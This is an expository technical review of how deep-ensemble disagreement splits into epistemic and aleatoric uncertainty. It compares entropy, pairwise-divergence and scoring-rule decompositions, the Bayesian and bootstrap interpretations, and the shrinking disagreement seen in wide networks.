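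The usual reply is that mutual information measures an expected gain in knowledge rather than ignorance, as in the work of Houlsby and colleagues. The coins support this reading. One toss of the untested coin lowers the entropy of the distribution over $\alpha$ by 0.193 nats, while one toss of the coin with identical sides removes all 0.693 nats of it. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, also defend ranking the coin with identical sides higher. They argue that uncertainty about a prediction should depend on how different the possible predictions are, not on how many there are.

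The ranking changes if the forecaster can toss each coin more than once. Ten tosses provide an expected 0.854 nats of information about the untested coin, but still only 0.693 about the coin with identical sides. Mutual information for a single label therefore ranks inputs by the information expected from one more label, which can differ from how much there is left to learn. Wimmer and colleagues are right that it doesn't measure ignorance, but this matters less when choosing the next example to label.

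Even for choosing which examples to label, mutual information can be a poor guide, because a label can be informative about parameters that have little effect on the predictions a user cares about (*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, 2023). Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues tested this use with ensembles of five small image classifiers in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024). On handwritten digits, choosing examples by mutual information worked as well as choosing them by total entropy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, total entropy did better, and mutual information did no better than random choice.

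Another objection is that mutual information depends on where the predictions are centred as well as how widely they spread. Wimmer and colleagues compare a probability spread evenly between 30% and 70% with one spread evenly between 45% and 85%. They think the epistemic uncertainty should be equal because the widths are equal, but mutual information is higher for the second. They report 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but evaluating the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the difference is real but small.

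The effect is stronger near certainty. Two members at 45% and 55% have a mutual information of 0.005 nats, while members at 89% and 99% have 0.026. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive a formula that explains this. For two classes, a large training set and a model that can represent the truth, mutual information is approximately

$$I\approx\frac{\text{variance of the predicted probability}}{2p(1-p)},$$

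where $p$ is the true probability. The denominator shrinks as $p$ approaches 0% or 100%. This seems reasonable, since the members at 89% and 99% differ elevenfold about how often the less likely class occurs. A user who cares about differences in percentage points would still prefer a measure without this property.

Wimmer and colleagues also claim, apparently wrongly, that mutual information can fail to rise when the possible predictions spread out around the same mean. Entropy is concave, so spreading the predictions around a fixed mean lowers their average entropy but leaves the total entropy unchanged, which must raise mutual information. Their example goes from two equally likely probabilities, 45% and 95%, to the uniform distribution, which also moves the mean from 70% to 50%. Mutual information still rises, from 0.168 to 0.193.

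Wimmer and colleagues question whether the two parts should sum to the total. Suppose that total and epistemic uncertainty share a scale and are both at its maximum before the learner has seen any data. If the parts sum to the total, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even though the outcome may be very noisy. They suggest that subtracting an ideal epistemic measure from the total would give only a lower bound on the noise. The entropy split avoids this contradiction because mutual information isn't at its maximum for a learner who knows nothing, a property they had already objected to.

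### When the aleatoric estimate is itself uncertain

The average entropy estimates the true noise well if the members agree and are right. If they disagree, at most one of them can be right, and the average entropy may not match that of any member. If one member predicts 90% and the other 50%, the aleatoric estimate is 0.509 nats. The true value is 0.325 if the first member is right and 0.693 if the second is. For the untested coin, the estimate is 0.5, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.693. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise.

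The members at 99% and 1% show the problem most clearly. Both predict very little noise, so the aleatoric estimate is 0.056. But their predictions contradict each other, and the true probability could be 50%. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, contrast two kinds of disagreement in a task with three classes. In one, every member assigns nearly all the probability to a single class, which taken literally means that the noise is low. In the other, the predictions are scattered over the whole range, so the amount of noise is itself uncertain. In practice, they recommend interpreting both as high epistemic uncertainty.

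Wimmer and colleagues looked for this problem by training ensembles of ten networks on between 1% and 100% of the available images. They expected the aleatoric estimate to approach its final value from below. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, it instead started high and fell as the training set grew, and the decline was clear on CIFAR-10. More photographs can't make a given photograph less ambiguous, so the aleatoric estimate must have included some of the networks' epistemic uncertainty. A mistake that all the members share can have the same effect.

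In another test, they trained networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. The deep ensemble's epistemic and aleatoric estimates both rose. With a Laplace approximation, which samples weights from a bell curve around a single trained network, nearly all of the increase was epistemic. The size of each estimate therefore depends on both the formula and how the researcher generates the predictions.

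Wimmer and colleagues also shrank images to 3 by 3 pixels. This raised the aleatoric estimate but left the epistemic estimate low and almost constant, though they had expected it to rise somewhat. This result is weaker evidence against the split, since a network trained on many tiny images can learn that they are ambiguous.

### Comparing members with each other

Mutual information compares each member with the ensemble's average. In their 2023 paper, Schweighofer and colleagues object that this treats the average as if it were the truth. A coin with two heads or two tails has an average of 50%, but neither possible coin has that chance of heads. They propose comparing every member with every other member instead:

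$$K=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_m\sum_{m'}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,p_{m'}).$$

The aleatoric estimate stays the same. The new epistemic estimate is mutual information plus the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_m)$, so it is never smaller than mutual information. For two members that predict 90% and 50%, the terms are 0.102 and 0.118, which sum to 0.220. For 99% and 1%, the sum is 2.25. The estimate is infinite if one member assigns zero probability to a class and another assigns it a positive probability.

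The pairwise measure can distinguish ensembles that have the same entropy split. An ensemble whose two members predict 20% and 80% has almost the same total, aleatoric and epistemic values as the untested coin, but its pairwise divergence is 0.416, compared with 0.5 for the coin. The main objection of Wimmer and colleagues still applies, because the new measure also ranks the coin with identical sides above the untested one.

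On ImageNet, Schweighofer and colleagues used both measures to detect photographs of objects outside the training classes. The pairwise measure raised the AUROC of MC dropout from 68.2% to 72.0%, but for an ensemble of separately trained networks it made almost no difference (71.7% against 71.8%). On difficult photographs of the training classes, the pairwise measure did slightly worse for that ensemble, at 88.0% against 89.0%.

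The 2024 paper extends the idea to nine measures, which differ in the model used for prediction and the approximation used for the true model. Aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of the predicting model's output. If the predicting model is the ensemble average $\bar p$, all of the predictive entropy counts as aleatoric. The epistemic part is then the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_m)$ over the members, so the total exceeds the predictive entropy by that amount.

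### Changing the scoring rule

Log loss is only one proper scoring rule, and each of the others gives its own split. For a rule $\ell$, let $H_\ell(p)$ be the expected loss of forecasting the true distribution $p$, and let $D_\ell(q,p)$ be the extra loss from forecasting $q$ instead. Then

$$H_\ell(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H_\ell(p_m)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_\ell(\bar p,p_m).$$

Log loss gives the entropy split. Hofman and colleagues develop the wider family of such splits in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024). According to Schweighofer and colleagues, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) derive a similar family from the expected loss at each input, which they estimate with Bayesian methods. For log loss, this approach yields both mutual information and the pairwise measure.

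With the Brier score, the epistemic part is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) uses this measure for ensembles that forecast El Niño, and notes that it equals the ensemble's improvement over its members' average score. Suppose two members again give the first class probabilities of 90% and 50%. If that class occurs, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26, and the ensemble scores 0.18. If the second class occurs, the average is 1.06 and the ensemble scores 0.98. The improvement is 0.08 either way, so users can calculate it without knowing the label. With two classes, the measure depends only on the gap between the members' probabilities, not on where they lie, so it satisfies the location requirement that mutual information violates.

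Zero-one loss is another option, and it counts only whether the top class is right. Under this loss, the epistemic part of the same ensemble's uncertainty is zero, because the ensemble picks the first class and the member at 50% does not give the second a higher probability. Hofman and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) for choosing the rule to suit the task. Zero-one loss suits a system that only has to pick a class, while log loss or the Brier score suits one whose users rely on the probabilities.

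### Gating by variance

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, adjust the predictions before splitting them. They multiply each class's probability by a gate,

$$\Gamma_k(y)=1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu(y)}{k\,\sigma(y)}\right),$$

and rescale the results to add up to one. Here $\mu(y)$ and $\sigma(y)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the members' probabilities for class $y$, and the user chooses $k$. The gate shrinks classes on which the members disagree relative to their mean. For members at 90% and 50% with $k=1$, the second class shrinks more, and the members move to 91.8% and 55.5%. Total uncertainty falls from 0.611 to 0.576, so disagreement makes this ensemble more confident.

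They also propose a single score based on the two most likely classes, $i$ and $j$:

$$1-\mu(i)\left[1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu(i)-\mu(j)}{\sigma(i)+\sigma(j)}\right)\right].$$

The score, called the gated margin, is high when the two classes have similar probabilities or the members disagree about them. It takes little computation because it doesn't require entropies or comparisons between pairs of members. But it combines the two kinds of uncertainty. It reaches its maximum of 1 both when two members each assign a class 50% and when one assigns it 99% and the other 1%.

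### When the measures rank inputs differently

The next table compares the measures on six pairs of members. All the columns except the last estimate only the epistemic part.

| Members | Mutual information | Pairwise KL | Brier score | Zero-one loss | Gated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 90% and 50% | 0.102 | 0.220 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.56 |
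| 99.9% and 60% | 0.161 | 0.649 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.193 | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.637 | 2.252 | 0.480 | 0.49 | 1 |

When the members nearly agree, the pairwise divergence is about twice the mutual information, so both rank inputs in the same order. The rankings can differ when one member gives a class almost no probability. For example, suppose two members give one of two classes probabilities of 99.9% and 60% on one input, and 80% and 20% on another. The pairwise divergence is higher for the first input, while the mutual information is higher for the second. Zero-one loss ranks an input with probabilities of 55% and 45% above one with 90% and 50%, because the members disagree about which class to choose only on the first.

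Schweighofer and colleagues found a similar pattern in ensembles of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mutual information and the pairwise measure ranked ordinary test images in much the same order, but their rankings agreed less on LSUN, a set of scene photographs that the networks had not trained on. The choice of measure therefore matters most on unfamiliar inputs, where members are more likely to make confident but conflicting predictions.

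## What disagreement between ensemble members measures

The members of a deep ensemble share a design and a training set, so only differences in their random seeds can make them disagree. Although the programmer chooses the seeds arbitrarily, this disagreement can reflect epistemic uncertainty about the relation between input and outcome if the training data leave several answers open and the seed determines which one a network learns.

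### Separate solutions

Training moves a network's weights towards a region where the loss is low, and a large network has many such regions. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) examined whether networks with different seeds learn different functions. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and compared snapshots from a single training run with networks from separate runs.

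Snapshots from one training run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Networks from separate runs had weight vectors at nearly right angles to each other, and their predictions differed much more than those from a single run. The difference in weights alone is weak evidence that the networks learned different functions, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weight vector but not the function.

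The researchers then compared separate training runs with several ways of sampling networks around a single solution, as many approximate Bayesian methods do. They drew five networks with each method and measured how much their predictions differed on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate runs | 0.384 |
| Random steps away from one solution | 0.155 |
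| Snapshots from one run | 0.153 |
| Bell curve over five directions in weight space | 0.087 |
| Bell curve with independent weights | 0.034 |

The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the mutual information of an ensemble. The printed formula does not divide by the number of members, so the values may be five times too large, but this would not change their ratios. Separate runs diverged about 2.5 times as much as the best alternative and 11 times as much as the worst.

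A method can always produce more varied networks by moving further from the trained solution, but this makes them less accurate. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted variety against accuracy and found that separate training runs offered the best trade-off. The advantage of separate runs was larger for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

Separately trained networks still share mistakes. If two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes made errors independently, they would disagree on 18.9% of images. The researchers calculated this limit for any accuracy, and none of their separately trained networks reached it.

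Earlier studies had found that curved paths of low loss connect the solutions, even though the loss is high halfway along a straight line between two of them. Fort and colleagues built such a path and found that the predictions changed along it while accuracy barely did. Many functions therefore fit the training data about equally well, and the data are not enough to choose between them. This is the best reason to interpret disagreement between seeds as epistemic uncertainty.

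When the researchers varied the initial weights and the order of the training examples separately, the initial weights had the larger effect, although the order mattered more at higher learning rates. On graphics processors, even two runs with the same initial weights and order did not produce exactly the same predictions.

### The Bayesian interpretation

A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the weights $w$ and updates it according to how well each setting predicts the training data $D$. The result is the posterior distribution $p(w\mid D)$. To predict an outcome, the Bayesian averages over all possible weights:

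$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that an ensemble instead approximates the Bayesian integral over the posterior well, because it replaces the posterior with several points rather than the single point used in ordinary training.

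Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, state the assumptions for regression. Training often adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With a Gaussian prior over the weights, the penalised loss equals the negative log posterior density up to a constant, so each member ends near a local peak of the posterior. Giving every peak equal weight leads to the usual formulas for an ensemble's mean and variance.

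Five ensemble members only crudely approximate a distribution over millions of weights. Wilson and Izmailov reply that the goal is to compute the average prediction over that distribution, which does not require an accurate approximation of the distribution itself. If two settings of the weights give almost the same function, including the second changes the average little. A few points in different regions can therefore improve the estimate more than many points in one region.

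Wilson and Izmailov also respond to the objection that combining models is different from Bayesian averaging. Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis is right and spreads weight across several until the data identify it. Some ensemble methods instead combine hypotheses into a model that none of them could express alone, and they keep doing so however much data there is. Wilson and Izmailov group deep ensembles with Bayesian averaging, because all members have the same architecture and should converge as the posterior narrows.

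One test of the approximation used a one-dimensional regression problem small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). This slow but accurate method moves through the space of weights and, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The reference combined 200 HMC runs, and the ensemble contained 50 separately trained networks. In the gaps between clusters of data, the ensemble's uncertainty resembled the reference. A standard Bayesian approximation around a single solution was far too confident there, and drawing more samples from it hardly helped.

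### Where ensembles depart from the posterior

Other comparisons with long sampling runs are less favourable. On a toy problem in the tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), an ensemble did better than a simple variational approximation, but its mean and spread clearly differed from those obtained by sampling. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports a comparison with HMC, run on modern networks using hundreds of Google's AI chips. Deep ensembles generalised well, but their predictive distributions differed from HMC's.

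The same study found that networks sampled with HMC detected out-of-distribution inputs well but predicted surprisingly poorly when the inputs shifted. A method can therefore approximate the posterior more closely without being more useful. The posterior also depends on the prior, and nobody has a well-founded prior over the weights of a large network.

Part of the difference comes from how often each solution appears. A posterior sampler visits a region in proportion to its probability, while an ensemble reaches it as often as training from random starting points leads there. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Wild and colleagues (2023) with a more rigorous link between ensembles and variational Bayesian inference, but still concludes that ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian approaches.

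An ensemble also doesn't capture the width of the posterior around each peak. Suppose a model has a single parameter, a coin's chance of heads, and the data are ten tosses with eight heads. Minimising log loss gives 80% from every starting point, so the members agree perfectly and the mutual information is zero. Yet a uniform prior gives a posterior with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Similarly, an ensemble of any model whose loss has a single minimum shows no epistemic uncertainty, however little data it is trained on.

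Several methods add the missing width around each member. Hoffmann and Elster place a Gaussian around the last-layer weights of each trained member, which adds a term to the epistemic variance that shrinks to zero as the data grow. Their method requires no change to training. They note that omitting the term hardly affects the total uncertainty if noise dominates, but can make the epistemic part much too small. Wilson and Izmailov fit a Gaussian around each member using weights from late in its training run. This gave a clearly better log loss than an ordinary ensemble on heavily blurred photographs.

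*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) reports that adding random perturbations such as dropout to an ensemble brought it closer to the HMC posterior in several settings. But *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that large enough plain ensembles generally match or beat ensembles of Bayesian neural networks on data like the training data. How widely the members' predictions spread seems to matter more for the size of the epistemic estimate than for the quality of predictions on such data.

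### Seed variation and data-sampling variation

Jain and Bates ask, without using a prior, how much a prediction would have changed if the training set had been a different sample from the same source. A deep ensemble leaves out this data-sampling variation.

Researchers usually can't collect a hundred new training sets, but they can simulate them with the bootstrap. Jain and Bates use a version that gives each training example a random weight and trains the model on the reweighted data. For the coin with eight heads in ten tosses, the reweighted estimates have a standard deviation of 12.1 percentage points, almost the same as the posterior's 12.0. Their mutual information is 0.046 nats, compared with 0.039 for the posterior.

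Jain and Bates prove that, under certain assumptions, the ratio of the two mutual informations approaches one as the dataset grows. Both then shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples. For the coin, both are close to $1/(2n)$ nats after a large number $n$ of tosses, or about 0.0005 nats after 1,000.

Training a neural network on reweighted data involves a seed as well. Write $p_{d,s}$ for the prediction from reweighted dataset $d$ and seed $s$, $\bar p_d$ for the average over seeds, and $\bar p$ for the average over everything. The bootstrap estimate then splits into two parts:

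$$I_b=\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_d\big[H(\bar p_d)\big]}_{\text{data sampling}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_d\big[H(\bar p_d)-\mathbb{E}_s H(p_{d,s})\big]}_{\text{seeds}}.$$

Suppose two seeds predict 90% and 50% when trained on one dataset, and 80% and 20% when trained on another. The disagreement between seeds, measured by mutual information, is 0.102 nats for the first dataset and 0.193 for the second, for an average of 0.147. The disagreement between the datasets' mean predictions, 70% and 50%, adds only 0.021, so seeds account for 88% of the total of 0.168.

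Jain and Bates measured both parts on four classification tasks. For CIFAR-10, the skin lesions and the news articles, they trained ten networks on each of ten reweighted datasets, plus an ordinary ensemble of ten. For ImageNet, they used four instead of ten. The table gives the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin when each quantity is plotted against the seed part, with one point per test example.

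| Task | Data-sampling part | Ordinary ensemble's estimate | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles (AG News) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part made up roughly 65% to 83% of the total, and the data-sampling part made up the rest. The ordinary ensemble's estimates closely matched the seed part but were slightly smaller, perhaps because reweighting leaves a network with less effective data. On CIFAR-10, reweighting lowered the average accuracy of single networks from 83% to 80%.

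The true share of data sampling may be even smaller, because an average over a few seeds still contains some seed variation, which makes the datasets look more different than they are. If the researchers used plain averages, as their description suggests, the leftover variation raises the slope by about one divided by the number of seeds, which is 0.25 on ImageNet and 0.1 on the other tasks.

However, short training may have exaggerated the role of seeds. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 epochs (passes through the training set), while Zamyatin and colleagues reached 94% accuracy with the same design. For ImageNet, Jain and Bates shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, and single networks reached 55% accuracy.

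A further experiment fits their account but is weaker evidence. Starting from one trained digit classifier, they estimated how reweighting the data would change its predictions, without retraining it. The mutual information was about a tenth of that from MC dropout. They suspect the estimate was low because a single network has no variation across random seeds, but dropout is a questionable standard of comparison.

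### What the theorems cover

Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is correct for large datasets. Their theorems support this less than they seem to, because they assume that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities, that enough data would identify that setting, and that training finds almost the best weights for each reweighted dataset. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two assumptions are doubtful for deep networks and that the result may not hold for small datasets.

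These assumptions also leave almost no room for seed variation. If a dataset has one best solution and training always finds it, nearly all of the bootstrap estimate must come from data sampling. The paper's illustration uses logistic regression with two parameters, for which 100 bootstrap fits closely resemble 100 posterior samples. Logistic regression normally has a single best solution, so a deep ensemble of these models would show no disagreement.

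The theorems show that data-sampling variation matches the Bayesian answer in well-behaved models, and the experiments show that seed variation is larger in neural networks. Neither shows that seed variation matches the Bayesian answer in neural networks. The evidence for that comes from comparisons with HMC, and it is mixed.

### A test against a reference distribution

Jiménez and colleagues use much the same decomposition in their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning but judge ensembles more harshly. They argue that ensembles omit data-sampling variation and any error that all the trained networks share.

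Their main example is a regression problem with a known answer:

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\text{noise},\qquad \text{noise variance}=x^4.$$

Between 0 and 0.4, the curve oscillates more than seven times and has almost no noise. Between 0.4 and 1, it is smooth but the noise grows quickly. Good estimates should therefore show mainly epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and mainly aleatoric uncertainty above it.

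Because Jiménez and colleagues know the formula, they can draw new training sets instead of imitating them. They drew 20 and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. They call the predictions from these 200 networks the reference distribution. Its variance is the sum of a seed part and a data-sampling part. The seed part is the average variance between seeds on the same dataset, and the data-sampling part is the variance between the datasets' mean predictions.

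The seed part was larger at almost every test point, as in the experiments of Jain and Bates, and the two parts were strongly correlated. The epistemic variance of an ordinary ensemble of ten was well below the total. With 100 training points, it averaged 0.007, compared with 0.041 for the reference distribution. With 500, the averages were 0.004 and 0.013. The researchers attribute the gap to the missing data-sampling part. But that part can hardly explain the whole gap if seeds produce more than half of the total, so the ensemble probably missed some seed variation as well.

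They repeated the test on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, using the logarithm of trip duration as the outcome. They divided the trips into 100 separate training sets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. The reported differences imply an average variance of 0.0129 for the reference distribution, of which 0.0096 comes from seeds and 0.0033 from data sampling. The ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, or 64% of the total.

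The data-sampling part is about a third as large as the seed part here, well within the range that Jain and Bates found. So the two papers differ more about whether two thirds is enough than about the measurements. It may be enough for ranking inputs, because inputs with high seed variation also tend to have high data-sampling variation. Measuring the size of the epistemic uncertainty would require scaling the estimate up, but the right factor differs between tasks and takes a lot of compute to measure.

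Bootstrapping did not recover the missing part in these experiments, although in principle it should have. Ensembles trained on bootstrap samples had about the same epistemic variance as ordinary ones, at 0.006 on the synthetic problem with 100 points and 0.0082 on the taxi trips. Jain and Bates, however, found a clear contribution from reweighting. They kept every example in each dataset, while Jiménez and colleagues gave each member a sample of 60% of the data. It isn't clear why this would make such a difference.

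Jiménez and colleagues also state that all the methods they tested fall below the reference distribution, but their results include exceptions. For example, on the synthetic problem with 100 points, HMC produced an average epistemic variance of 2.1, about 50 times the reference value. They take this as a sign that the HMC networks had not learned the task.

### Shared errors that look like noise

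Bias is the part of the error that remains after averaging predictions over training sets and seeds. If every network smooths over the oscillations in the same way, retraining with new seeds or new samples of the same size will not reveal the error. If the networks also output a variance, that variance can include the error as if it were noise.

For a given predicted mean, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance $v$ equals the average squared error. If the true mean at an input is $f$, the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, and the network predicts a mean of $\hat\mu$, this gives

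$$v=\sigma^2+(f-\hat\mu)^2.$$

The best predicted variance is therefore the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. If the noise variance is 0.04 and the mean is off by 0.4, the network should predict a variance of $0.04+0.16=0.20$, five times the noise variance. If all the members make the same error, the ensemble's estimate of aleatoric variance is 0.20 and its estimate of epistemic variance is zero, even though 0.16 of the 0.20 comes from error that a better model could remove.

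When members err in opposite directions, the ensemble counts the same errors twice, once as aleatoric uncertainty and again as epistemic. If one member is 0.4 too high and another is 0.4 too low, their average is exactly right. Each still predicts a variance of 0.20, and their disagreement adds 0.16, so the ensemble reports a total variance of 0.36 when only the noise variance of 0.04 remains.

This derivation applies to errors on the training data. A network that memorises its training points makes only small errors on them, so it may predict too little noise. In a region without data, the variance output has no errors to learn from.

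In the synthetic regression, the ensemble failed as the derivation predicts. On the left, it missed the oscillations, greatly overestimated the noise and gave a low epistemic estimate. With 100 training points, its average bias was 0.147, which squared is 0.022, about three times its epistemic variance. Across the methods, bias was largely uncorrelated with the epistemic estimates, so rescaling disagreement can't correct for it.

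The taxi data are less worrying. The ensemble's average noise variance was 0.1222, only 0.0004 away from the value that the researchers treat as the truth, although the gap was larger where the bias was high. However, that value comes from five networks trained on all the trips, so it would include any bias that remains with the full dataset. The missing epistemic variance of 0.0046 is also small compared with the noise, so including it would hardly widen a prediction interval for a trip.

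### Can more data remove seed variation?

Jiménez and colleagues define the seed part as uncertainty that remains even with infinite data, but in their simulation it shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 500 points. They find this unsurprising because the starting point matters less when the data constrain the network more. Some seed variation may never disappear, since training can stop at different imperfect solutions even when the data would determine the answer.

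Because seeds dominate, Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would. This is true of the random part of the ensemble's prediction. If the members' probabilities have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation of their average is about 4.5 points for an ensemble of five and 1 point for an ensemble of 100. But the members of the larger ensemble disagree with each other as much as those of the smaller one. Disagreement therefore measures the uncertainty from choosing a single network.

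An ensemble's average prediction can be stable and still be poor. If half of all seeds lead to a rule that predicts 5% and half to one that predicts 95%, an ensemble of 1,000 networks will predict nearly 50% every time. Only new data or a better model can settle which rule is right. If the networks differ only because training stopped too early, a larger ensemble or longer training may be enough. Both situations can produce the same mutual information, so a user can't decide from that alone whether to collect more data.

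Falling disagreement also does not show that the networks have learned the right answer. As Jiménez and colleagues added data to the synthetic problem, the ensemble's epistemic estimate fell steadily, even on the left, where its predictions were still far from the true curve.

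## Why disagreement shrinks in larger and pretrained networks

The members of an ensemble usually agree more as their training set grows, which fits the interpretation of disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. They often also agree more when each network is larger but the data are unchanged. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats this second effect as a fault. According to the paper, epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data and rise with the model's expressive power, because a more flexible model can fit the same examples in more ways. But training doesn't sample evenly from all the fits a model allows. If training from different seeds produces similar functions, an ensemble of more flexible networks can show less disagreement.

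### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles of $M$ networks, a case in which disagreement has to shrink. Each member's prediction is the average of its $M$ networks' predictions. As $M$ grows, every member's prediction approaches the average over all seeds, so the members end up making the same prediction. If the predictions of single networks have variance $v$, the members' predictions have variance $v/M$.

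The chain rule for mutual information shows where the disagreement goes. Write $Y$ for the label, $G$ for a randomly chosen group and $J$ for a randomly chosen network within it. Then

$$\underbrace{I(Y;G,J)}_{\text{among all networks}}=\underbrace{I(Y;G)}_{\text{between groups}}+\underbrace{I(Y;J\mid G)}_{\text{within groups}}.$$

A large group contains almost the full variety of trained networks. The disagreement within each group therefore approaches the disagreement among all networks, and the between-group term approaches zero.

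Suppose four networks give one of two classes probabilities of 10%, 10%, 90% and 90%. Their mutual information is 0.368 nats. If the networks are split into two groups, each with one low and one high prediction, both groups average 50% and all of the mutual information lies within the groups. If one group has both low predictions and the other has both high ones, it all lies between the groups. The total is the same either way, and a user who keeps the individual predictions can still calculate it.

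Kirsch first demonstrated the effect on a sine curve with four training points, using ten groups of between one and 64 small networks. The larger the groups, the less they disagreed with one another, even between the training points. Ten random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, also disagreed less as the number of trees per forest increased.

In a second experiment, Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. The networks were Wide-ResNet-28-1 according to the paper's text and appendix, but ResNet-50 according to the results caption. As the groups grew, mutual information on SVHN's house-number images shrank towards zero, and its AUROC for distinguishing them from CIFAR-10 images gradually fell. He acknowledges that the drop in AUROC may look modest, but considers it large enough to separate the best methods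 from simple baselines such as entropy.

Some of this decline may come from having fewer groups. An average over $S$ groups captures only $1-1/S$ of the variance between them. Going from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve therefore reduces the expected variance by a factor of 23, where a factor of 12 comes from averaging within groups and the rest from having fewer groups. Shrinking every score by the same factor would not change the AUROC, but a score based on two groups is also much noisier. For normally distributed predictions, a variance estimated from two values has a relative standard error of 141%, compared with 29% for 24 values. The sine-curve experiment avoids this problem because it always uses ten groups.

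### Wider networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, looked for the same effect in ordinary ensembles. They trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks with two hidden layers, varying the layer width and the number of training images. On MNIST, mutual information fell as they added data, as expected, but it also fell as they made the networks wider. MC dropout showed the same pattern. Accuracy did not drop for the larger networks, so overfitting doesn't easily explain the second drop in mutual information.

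On CIFAR-10, Fellaji and Pennerath found that disagreement dipped among large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to be highest. They call this dip the epistemic uncertainty hole. An ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks showed a related problem on the same dataset. Its mutual information rose as the training set grew to about 1,000 images, and only then began to fall. Below that size, mutual information also did little to separate the images the ensemble got wrong from those it got right.

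The hole made the ensembles worse at detecting unfamiliar images. With large networks and little data, the AUROC on SVHN was below 50%, so the house numbers tended to get lower epistemic scores than the familiar photographs. This also happened with small networks and plenty of data, and the researchers could not explain why. Large networks with plenty of data worked well. On MNIST, the ensembles had higher average scores on unfamiliar images at every network size, but the gap narrowed as the networks grew.

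Kirsch repeated the MNIST experiment with ensembles of ten networks. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many. The unfamiliar images came from Fashion-MNIST. Mutual information is in nats.

| Width | Mutual information, MNIST | Mutual information, Fashion-MNIST | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 5.7 | 82.4% |
| 4× | 0.0233 | 0.192 | 8.2 | 84.0% |
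| 8× | 0.0182 | 0.162 | 8.9 | 84.2% |
| 32× | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 10.0 | 84.7% |
| 128× | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 11.5 | 84.8% |

Accuracy on the digits stayed between 98% and 99%. Mutual information fell by 76% on the digits but only 52% on the clothes, so detection improved slightly. A smaller epistemic estimate therefore doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse, but it does cause trouble for a user with a fixed threshold. For example, a rule that sends every input above 0.15 nats to a person would catch far fewer of the clothes with the wide networks than with the narrow ones.

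### The hypothesis of implicit ensembling

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network may act as an implicit ensemble. Each unit combines many signals from the layer below, and pooling layers average features from different parts of an image. A wider network averages more of these signals. If they vary as the predictions of separate ensemble members do, an ensemble of wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles. He says that other explanations could fit the same results.

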